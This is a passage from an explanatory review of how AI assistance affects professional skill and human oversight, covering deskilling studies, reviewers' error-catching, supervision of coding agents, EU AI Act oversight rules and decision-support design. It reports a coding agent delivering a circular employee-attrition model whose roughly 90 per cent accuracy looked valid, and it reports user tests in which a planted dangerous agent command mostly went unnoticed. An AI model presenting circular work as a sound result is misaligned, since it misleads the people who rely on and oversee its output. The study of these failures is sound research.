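The Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss, though. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. If so, they had little reason to get worse once they no longer had it.

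Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, reported more encouraging results from a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. They compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In the rooms without AI, detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

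A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure. Either way, the result concerns how well doctors work while using AI and provides little evidence about whether they lose skill.

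### Radiology, software and accounting

There is even less direct evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026, though not exhaustively, and based the review's findings on nine primary studies. Only the Polish study measured whether doctors had lost skill. The radiology experiments in the review show how wrong or missing AI advice affects radiologists while they are using AI, not whether they lose skill.

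Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected help from a computer. This too could be a drop in effort that ends when readers stop expecting help.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for its evidence about software, but the programmers in that trial were new to the Trio library and had no skill with it to lose. Some developers refused to join METR's study because they might have to work without AI, but they may still have been able to code well alone. To find out whether programmers lose skills they already have, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided work before and after a long period of AI use.

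The best example from office work involves older software without AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years without practice is a far more plausible cause of forgetting than three months of using a tool on alternate days.

### Fear of losing skills

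Scientific American reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures do not measure how many nurses and physicians have become worse at their jobs.

People can also worry about over-reliance on AI before they have used it at work. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta. Seventy-nine per cent agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patient outcomes at risk, but only 39 per cent had used AI in their clinical work. Most of those who agreed therefore could not have been describing a decline they had noticed in their own skills from using it at work.

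Fear of losing a skill might be useful if it leads people to practise. But how worried or confident nurses feel about a skill may not reflect whether they still have it.

### Does skipping AI on familiar cases protect skill?

An expert who handles familiar cases without AI gets regular practice, which might preserve skill. None of the aviation or colonoscopy studies tested this, and Sánchez's review contains no test of it. The Polish doctors could not choose when to skip the AI, because it switched on and off automatically.

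The Polish results give some reason to doubt that regular unaided work prevents skill loss. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47 per cent of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it.

Familiar cases may also provide the wrong kind of practice. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suggest that the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Similarly, a radiologist who reads every ordinary pneumonia alone but asks AI about every strange scan gets plenty of practice at recognition but hardly any at working out difficult diagnoses, which is the skill that needs practice more if thinking skills fade fastest.

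People may also find it hard to practise their skills unaided at work. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which respondents said pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that monitoring systems will record their deviations. Less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones, though they presumably needed more practice.

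### When a skill may be worth losing

Losing a skill is not always bad. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) use the term "skill reallocation" for people practising one part of a job less because a tool does it reliably, and turning their attention to other parts. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for growths could spend more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots.

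Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the tool helps, how much unaided skill falls and how often the tool is available. If s is performance before the tool, u is unaided performance afterwards, and t is performance with the tool, then people do better overall when the tool is available for more than this share of their work:

(s − u) / (t − u)

In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If doctors who used it then lost six percentage points of unaided detection, as in Poland, their unaided rate would fall to 34.4 per cent. They would still find adenomas in more patients overall if they had AI for at least 30 per cent of their colonoscopies. With the Polish figures, though, even constant access to AI would not make up for the loss, because the doctors' detection rate with AI was lower than their rate before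 it arrived.

This calculation treats all adenomas as equally important, although the extra ones in the randomised trial were mostly small. It also assumes that performance with AI stays the same as unaided skill declines. That is reasonable for a calculator, which gives correct answers even to people who are bad at arithmetic, but less so for colonoscopy, because the AI can only mark a growth that the doctor has brought into view.

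Van de Sande and colleagues accept that people must keep the skills they need when a tool is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that recorded only its overall detection rate might see it rise for years without knowing how well its doctors would perform if the system failed.

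## Who can catch the model's mistakes

Oversight means a person's checking, correcting or stopping of what an AI system produces. To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the output, recognise that something is wrong, and have the time and authority to put it right. The share of errors that a reviewer catches is therefore

share looked at × share of those recognised × share of those corrected

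Suppose a reviewer opens half of the outputs, recognises 80 per cent of the errors in them and corrects 90 per cent of those. The reviewer then corrects 36 per cent of all errors. Recognising every error in the opened outputs would raise that figure only to 45 per cent, while opening every output would raise it to 72 per cent.

Expertise mostly helps people recognize mistakes. Very experienced radiologists, for example, followed fewer wrong suggestions than their juniors did. But experts may not check the model's output, and they often have the least time to do so.

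### A data task with a circular answer

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same task with a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Participants had 30 minutes for the task, which came from a hiring test that gave data scientists several days to do it without AI.

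Participants had to build a prototype model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions noted, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving.

When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, its solution was circular. It made up a rule for who counted as having left, based on certain columns of the data, and then trained a model to predict the result from the same columns. If the rule counted everyone with long hours and few meetings as having left, for example, a model given hours and meetings could learn the rule and score very well. The agent's models reached about 90 per cent accuracy or more, but this was no evidence that they could predict real departures.

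Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. After the task, the researchers asked participants what model they had built, what served as a proxy for leaving, which data the model used, and whether anything was wrong with it.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
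| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which data their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Noticed the circularity | 2 | 0 |

Novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete on a 100-point scale. Two designers produced fully complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. One of them had sent the agent only two prompts, first pasting in the instructions and asking for a plan, then asking whether the prototype met all the requirements.

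Three of the eight experts also scored zero on understanding. Ma and colleagues describe the low-scoring experts as very hands-off. One handed the work to three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," this participant said, adding that they usually worked this way. These experts may well have been able to recognise the problem, but they did not look closely enough to find it.

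Even among people who managed to build a model, expertise helped little. Four of the six experts' models and seven of the nine novices' models were circular, and none of those 11 people noticed. The two people who did notice the problem were both data scientists.

Careful work also took time that participants did not have. Four experts who steered the agent's method and criticised its output in detail completed, on average, only 16 per cent of their notebooks. Across all participants, those with high understanding scores completed 30 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those with low scores. A manager who saw only the notebooks might therefore have preferred the work of participants with low understanding.

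Participants who trusted AI more before the task were more satisfied and more confident in their output afterwards, but their notebooks were no better. A person's confidence in an AI-assisted analysis is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs checking. Participants with more expertise also tended to trust AI more. Only one expert was sceptical of AI, so the study provides little evidence about how such experts behave.

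The sample was small and came from one company, and participants may have misjudged their own expertise. Experts' understanding scores varied so widely that the gap between 51 and 22 per cent could be due to chance. The study also doesn't show that working hands-on caused people to understand more, since those who already understood the problem may have found it easier to get involved. The careful experts might have finished too if they'd had a week instead of half an hour. Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

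### Errors that reading does not reveal

In the second half of the session, the same participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without using AI. The analysis was supposed to show which employees were adopting an AI tool, but it left out everyone who had not adopted it. Seventy per cent of participants caught that mistake. The analysis also reported correlations of about −0.005 next to text explaining what a negative correlation would mean. Nobody pointed out that the correlations were practically zero.

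A reviewer can see the first mistake in the description of the method, but has to compare the text with the numbers to find the second. This helps explain why reading an AI's work line by line may achieve little. During the main task, one novice said they "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". That novice and another who read most of the agent's replies closely both scored 38 per cent for validity.

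Experts also miss many errors in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, and experts then checked the judgements. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct judgements. They caught 51 per cent of false positives but only 40 per cent of false negatives, which fits the older finding that people easily overlook what an automated aid fails to report.

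The experts seldom changed their own ratings of the videos, revising 21 per cent of them when the AI's judgement contained a planted error and 17 per cent when it was correct. Keeping one's own rating can be the right response to a wrong AI, so a low revision rate isn't necessarily a failure, and an organisation can't tell how many errors its reviewers notice by counting their revisions.

### How experienced users supervise agents

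An agent may take dozens of actions in an hour, so its user has to decide how many to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

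More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one prompt. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, users can oversee an agent well without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

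That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of interruptions. In about a third, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent from people who already had enough help to carry on alone. Turns may also be longer when the agent doesn't stop for approval, which leaves more time to interrupt.

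These users had more experience with the tool, but not necessarily more domain expertise. Someone with 750 sessions may know when Claude Code tends to get stuck and still not recognise a circular model. People who disliked the agent's work probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from their leaving.

In separate data on agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But a reviewer's knowledge would probably matter most on complex tasks.

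### The people who could judge may see the least

Suppose experts use AI only for hard cases, while novices use it for everything. The following invented figures illustrate what happens to the errors.

An insurance office has a team of novices and a team of experts. Each team handles 1,000 claims a month, of which 900 are routine and 100 are hard. The AI is wrong on 2 per cent of routine claims and 20 per cent of hard ones. Novices catch half of its errors on routine claims and a tenth of those on hard claims. Experts catch 60 per cent of its errors on hard claims and handle routine claims without the AI.

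| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handled with AI | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI errors | 38 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 11 | 12 |
| Errors that escape | 27 | 8 |

Experts are twice as good as novices at catching the AI's errors, but they see only 100 of its 1,100 outputs and 20 of its 58 errors. This is a selection problem: the people best able to judge the outputs see the fewest of them. If s is the share of AI errors that reach experts, E is the share of those that experts catch, and N is the share that novices catch of the rest, then the office catches

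s·E + (1 − s)·N

Here s is 0.34, E is 0.60 and N is 0.29, so the office catches 40 per cent of the AI's errors. Even if further training enabled the experts to catch every error they saw, the office would catch only 31 of the 58, or 53 per cent.

The experts' habit of skipping the AI on routine claims isn't always the better choice. If they get 1 per cent of those claims wrong on their own, they make nine errors that the table leaves out. If they instead used the AI, let it correct all nine, and caught 90 per cent of the AI's errors, only about two errors would escape. Skipping the AI would then be under-reliance, unless using it took too much time.

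How common this selection problem is depends on whether experts use AI less than novices, and the evidence is mixed. Taobao's best support staff used their assistant about half as often as the weakest staff. In software, though, many experienced developers refuse to work without AI. Anthropic found that an expert's prompt to Claude Code typically produced about five times as much output as a novice's. Experts in some fields may therefore get more AI output than novices, but they don't necessarily read it.

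An organisation can also send novices' work to experts for review. In the invented office, experts who checked the novices' 100 hard claims would find about 11 of the 18 errors the novices had missed in them. But the experts would have to check twice as many AI outputs as before.

### Reviewing twice as much code

At software companies, a colleague usually reviews a developer's change before it goes into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90 per cent of changes to AI.

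The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

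People reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read the code, since a good change may need no comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, but developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and some problems take years to appear. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out slower damage. The company also gave developers AI tools without spending limits, so reviewers at other companies might receive fewer changes.

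The study does not report how much of the review fell to experts. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined this in open-source projects, which accept code from almost anyone. After projects adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, their output grew, but their core contributors submitted 19 per cent less code and reviewed 6.5 per cent more. These experts saw other people's AI-assisted work during review, but they had less time for their own. A participant in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?"

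### What the EU AI Act requires

Reviewers also need permission to reject what the AI produces. The EU's AI Act addresses this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of its human oversight rule. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of the risk of automation bias.

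The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. That support could include enough time to check the output, but the article doesn't mention time.

Neither article applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The EU postponed both sets of rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III uses. The law firm Steptoe says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both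 articles.

When the rules do apply, awareness of automation bias may not help much. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does too little about the design and working conditions that cause people to over-rely on AI. Requiring competence isn't enough either, since Ma and colleagues' hands-off experts would probably have met that requirement.

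The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would miss 40 per cent of wrong matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 16 per cent. But two people who see the same poor photograph and the same high-confidence match will probably make some of the same mistakes. In Skitka's second experiment, having a partner reduced neither kind of error.

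### Where future reviewers will come from

Today's trainees will later have to review AI output. If people learn to recognise errors partly by doing the work and fixing their own mistakes, then AI that does the work for trainees may leave fewer people able to check it. As today's experts retire, there could be more AI output and fewer people who can judge it. Employers have limited reason to prevent this, because they pay for the training and a competitor may hire the people they trained.

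Some early evidence supports parts of this argument. When Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on a new library, those who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging, which is the skill a code reviewer needs. Trainees also learn from reviewers' comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that 62 per cent of the developers surveyed agreed that their review exchanges felt less like mentoring than before, and 19 per cent disagreed. One reason was that people sometimes had an AI agent handle the exchange.

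But the experiments on learning lasted from minutes to weeks, and it takes years to become a good reviewer. Medical students who trained with AI were later better at diagnosing lung cancer on their own, so the loss isn't inevitable. Trainees might also learn to review by reviewing, especially if someone tells them afterwards which errors they missed.

Another reply is that automated checks could do part of the work, so fewer human reviewers would be needed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while an automated check caught 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session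 to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the difference is very large, which suggests that people should not spend their attention on approving long runs of mostly harmless commands when software can do it better.

It is less clear that automated checks can replace an expert's judgement of whether an analysis makes sense. In Ma and colleagues' study, one novice had agents criticise each other's work and another asked the agent to check its own, but neither novice discovered that the model was circular. The researchers also used a language model to help grade the notebooks. Human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the item where the language model sometimes missed the same flaw. Newer models may well catch this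 flaw, but they will miss others.

Automated review can also create more work for people. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer in 2025 and found that the overall burden on maintainers grew. The tool sped up the review of code that people submitted, but the projects also received many more submissions. Human contributions later declined, while the rise in submissions from bots continued, and those took longer to review.

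Automated checks might reduce the number of reviewers an organisation needs, but someone still has to test the checks. Ma and colleagues knew that their grading model had missed circular analyses only because people with data science expertise had checked the notebooks themselves. An organisation without such people could count the errors its checks found but could not reliably estimate how many they had missed.

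## Fitting the help to the user's skill

Most AI tools give a trainee and a specialist the same answer in the same form. A tool could instead vary how much help it gives and when, or ask users to think before it shows them anything. Each of these changes helps some people and slows others down.

### Guidance that stops helping

Teachers had to fit help to a student's skill long before AI. Guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who know more, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. A student who has never calculated a drug dose, for instance, learns more from a worked example than from a question alone. But one who has calculated hundreds has to read through steps they already know and fit them to their own method, which takes attention away from the problem.

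Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, who pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Beginners learned more with strong support than with weak support, by 0.51 standard deviations, which means the typical beginner with strong support would outscore roughly 69 per cent of beginners with weak support. Learners who already knew a lot about a topic did better with weak support, by 0.43 standard deviations, enough for the typical one to outscore about 67 per cent of those with strong support. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities.

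One likely reason is that beginners have to hold many new facts in working memory at once, so they benefit when a teacher organises the material. People who already know most of the facts have room to explore. Close guidance may also make them feel less free and so less motivated.

These studies measured what people learned from teaching. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" here means narrow knowledge of a task, not high-level professional skill. A second-year student who has mastered one kind of dose calculation would count as an expert. The effect is a good reason to reduce a learner's support over time, but it doesn't show that a consultant works worse with an AI tool.

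*CaseMaster* (Ouyang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested structured AI help for medical students who were learning to present a patient's case to other doctors. The tool, built on GPT-4o, leads students through the patient's account, the findings, the diagnosis and the plan, in a standard order. Along the way, students can pick ready-made requests, such as one for a detailed example. The tool then scores the student's draft against a reference answer and points out gaps.

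Twelve students prepared one case with CaseMaster and another with a search engine, a text editor and, if they wanted, ChatGPT. Two educators rated the presentations on six aspects. The CaseMaster presentations scored significantly higher on only one, the clarity of the possible diagnoses, with a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 4. Students did not report a significantly lower workload with CaseMaster.

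Students with little experience presenting cases said the structure clarified their thinking. It suited one of the more experienced participants less well because they preferred to arrange ideas visually on slides. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this preference to experienced physicians, but the participant they quote was a graduate student who helped with training.

Five medical educators also tried the tool on two cases, and they spent very little time on its drafting help. They had seen similar cases before and found these easy. One said that going over a case had become "second nature". This is fairly direct evidence, though from a small group, that experts skip AI on familiar tasks. However, the educators were evaluating a training tool and had no patient to treat. All five valued the feedback on finished drafts, partly because it could save teachers time. The drafting help seems to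 have been redundant for them, but it is unknown whether it would have made their presentations worse, as a true reversal requires.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. In the simplest version for AI, users give their own answer before seeing the AI's, as in the quiz tournament. A doctor who has already written down a viral infection can't easily overlook that the AI diagnosed a bacterial one.

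An expert can answer a familiar case almost instantly, but still has to record the answer. If that takes ten seconds, a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day spends about 17 minutes recording answers. A novice may need several minutes to produce an answer little better than a guess. Committing to an answer could also make people cling to it, which would be a particular problem for confident experts who are wrong.

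*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the work on cognitive forcing in AI to a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. That study found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations of the AI's advice did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore pick one that did little to prevent errors.

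Explanations seem to help only when they make answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A pharmacist can quickly check a dose if the tool displays the patient's weight and the dose per kilogram. But a long argument for a diagnosis may take more work to check than the diagnosis itself.

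Forcing people to think doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. Three designs meant to force them to think failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy demanding thought.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most of this research used multiple-choice decisions. Ghosh and colleagues extended it to writing, with 214 participants. Before reviewing an AI draft, participants saw the AI's plan for producing it. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan. For example, a plan for summarising product reviews might assume that every review is genuine. Others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and the rest did both tasks or neither.

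Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining the two exercises worked less well. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to which design worked.

Another approach is to make it easier to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A form that accepts the AI's answer with one click but requires a written reason for changing it will probably encourage over-reliance, even among people who notice the error. Removing that requirement adds no time for users, unlike a forcing design.

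### Withholding some of the advice

Experts may stop paying attention to a tool that comments on everything. In an October 2026 experiment, Wolczynski and three co-authors tested whether less advice would keep experts interested. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered each question first, then saw advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could change their answer. They never learned whether their answers were right.

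For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. They had read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random, so the study did not test an AI that abstains when it is unsure. All the advice was correct, including the advice it withheld.

On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to another option. The table compares how often people accepted it.

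| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the other 340 people was not statistically significant, but the difference between the groups' responses was. People's belief in their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their accuracy did not.

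Abstention seems to have done more to stop the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice than to increase their interest. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57 per cent of the time before the two versions diverged and 41 per cent afterwards. Among those who experienced abstention, acceptance rose from 61 to 67 per cent. These figures come from few decisions, and the fall in the first group was only marginally significant.

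The researchers think that evaluating advice tires confident people, who did report a lighter mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden accounted for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. Another possibility is that the AI annoyed the group it always advised. In cases where the other group got no advice, the AI recommended that this group switch to an alternative that was often no better than their own choice. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement later accepted less advice, which counts against this explanation.

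Higher acceptance also does not necessarily mean better decisions, because each question had two good options and many people who followed the final advice just switched from one good option to the other. However, an exploratory analysis found that abstention improved the final accuracy of self-rated experts relative to everyone else.

A real tool that abstained when unsure would also spare people some of its worst advice. But it would leave novices without help on the cases they find hardest, and a blank space where advice would normally appear could lead to errors of omission. An explicit "no advice available" is therefore safer.

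### Letting the AI decide some cases

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases by itself instead of persuading people to follow good advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to choose those cases.

Their method needs an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, so that 90 per cent of the statements it rates as 90 per cent likely are true. Call the AI's probability x. Someone who always follows the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be how often people are right when they see that probability and make the decision themselves. The AI should decide whenever

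max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

If people who see a 90 per cent confidence rating from the AI are right only 80 per cent of the time, they are overruling it too often, and the organisation would do better to use the AI's answer alone. If the rating is 50 per cent and people are right 62 per cent of the time, they should decide.

The researchers estimated V with 1,501 American adults, who judged whether 30 factual statements were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned money for correct answers. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as the AI alone. But they did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent, and better when it was in between.

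About 2,000 other people then tested five arrangements.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three broad AI ratings | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the AI's probability | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's probability on every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 73.3 per cent. The best arrangement used both people and the AI, but showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

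People responded too weakly to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to stop neglecting the AI's information would add only 0.1. In an earlier study of radiologists, by contrast, the problem was that doctors gave too little weight to the AI's information. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, warnings about overconfidence would suit amateurs better than specialists.

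People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Without the AI's probabilities, they took an average of about 48 seconds per statement. Seeing a probability above 75 per cent cut that time by seven seconds, but seeing one between 25 and 75 per cent cut it by only one second. The lost effort made their own evidence only slightly worse, so it did less damage than overconfidence.

The statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people working alone, so asking an expert to check the AI may add little in familiar cases. If an ordinary pneumonia is easy for both a radiologist and an AI, for example, a radiologist asked to confirm the AI's reading may only glance at the scan. The radiologist could instead read the scan without the AI, or the hospital could let the AI handle it.

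The better choice depends on how accurate the radiologist is. The thresholds of 33 and 69 per cent apply to lay people checking facts, and experts would usually leave fewer cases to the AI. Suppose a specialist is right on 98 per cent of ordinary scans, whatever the AI's reading. The AI should then decide only when it is more than 98 per cent sure and that confidence is justified for this kind of patient.

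Handing familiar cases to the AI also takes away practice, which might matter most to trainees, because they usually learn on ordinary cases. And nobody would see the AI's confident mistakes unless the organisation sent a random sample of automated cases to experts. The organisation could also use that sample to check whether the AI was still calibrated.

As models improve, people have less to add. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.4 per cent on the same kind of statements when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best arrangement with this model would have people judge only 14 per cent of the statements, down from 46 per cent with GPT-4o, and would be just 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. They estimated that accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent if people made every decision after seeing the AI's probabilities.

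That estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, but they might trust a model more if it has a better record. When the researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test, so the model's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 per cent.

### Rules for trainees

A trainee's work is meant both to get the current case right and to make the trainee better at later ones. An AI aid that gives the answer often helps only with the current case. Four rules could protect learning, but the evidence from trials is much stronger for some than for others.

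| Rule | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hints before answers | Trials of hints instead of answers | Slower work, and a hint may not be enough for a beginner |
| Practice without AI | Trials against practice with AI, but not of how much to require | Slower work and more unfinished tasks |
| Tests without AI | Trials use them to measure learning, not to improve it | Time to set and mark them |
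| Delayed access to AI | Recommended only | Beginners go without useful help |

Hints have the best support. The guided mathematics tutor avoided most of the harm that an open chatbot caused, though its users learned no more than students without AI. Asking learners to explain concepts may also help. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people who used AI without any such structure rated their understanding highly but had the lowest test scores. Those who had to explain concepts back to the AI judged their understanding more accurately.

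A chess experiment shows why one kind of hint won't suit everyone. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players, from amateurs to masters, play full games with and without AI help. In the games with help, the AI either revealed the best move at critical moments or only flagged the position as important.

Both kinds of help were better than none. Revealing the move improved that move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Flagging the position helped less at the time but led to stronger play afterwards. The flag alone gave experts more than 70 per cent of the benefit of a revealed move, while weaker players gained less from it.

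An expert who knows that a chess position is critical can usually work out what to do, but a beginner may still choose badly. This fits the expertise reversal effect, but it complicates the rule of giving hints before answers. A trainee who can't use the hint "check the kidneys" may need to be told "this drug builds up when the kidneys fail", and eventually the correct dose. The chess experiment measured play during a game, so it doesn't show which kind of help makes people better players.

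Trials such as the one with the Trio library indirectly support practice without AI. But they compared working with AI to working without it, and did not test a timetable, such as one unaided day a week for a trainee who uses AI on the other four. Unaided practice also might not change people's habits, since starting without AI did not reduce later AI use in the study of simple chatbot tasks.

Tests without AI show what trainees can do, but it is less clear whether they make trainees study harder. The Trio programmers knew that a quiz was coming, and those with AI still learned less. Trainees would have a stronger reason to prepare for a test that decides whether they may work unsupervised.

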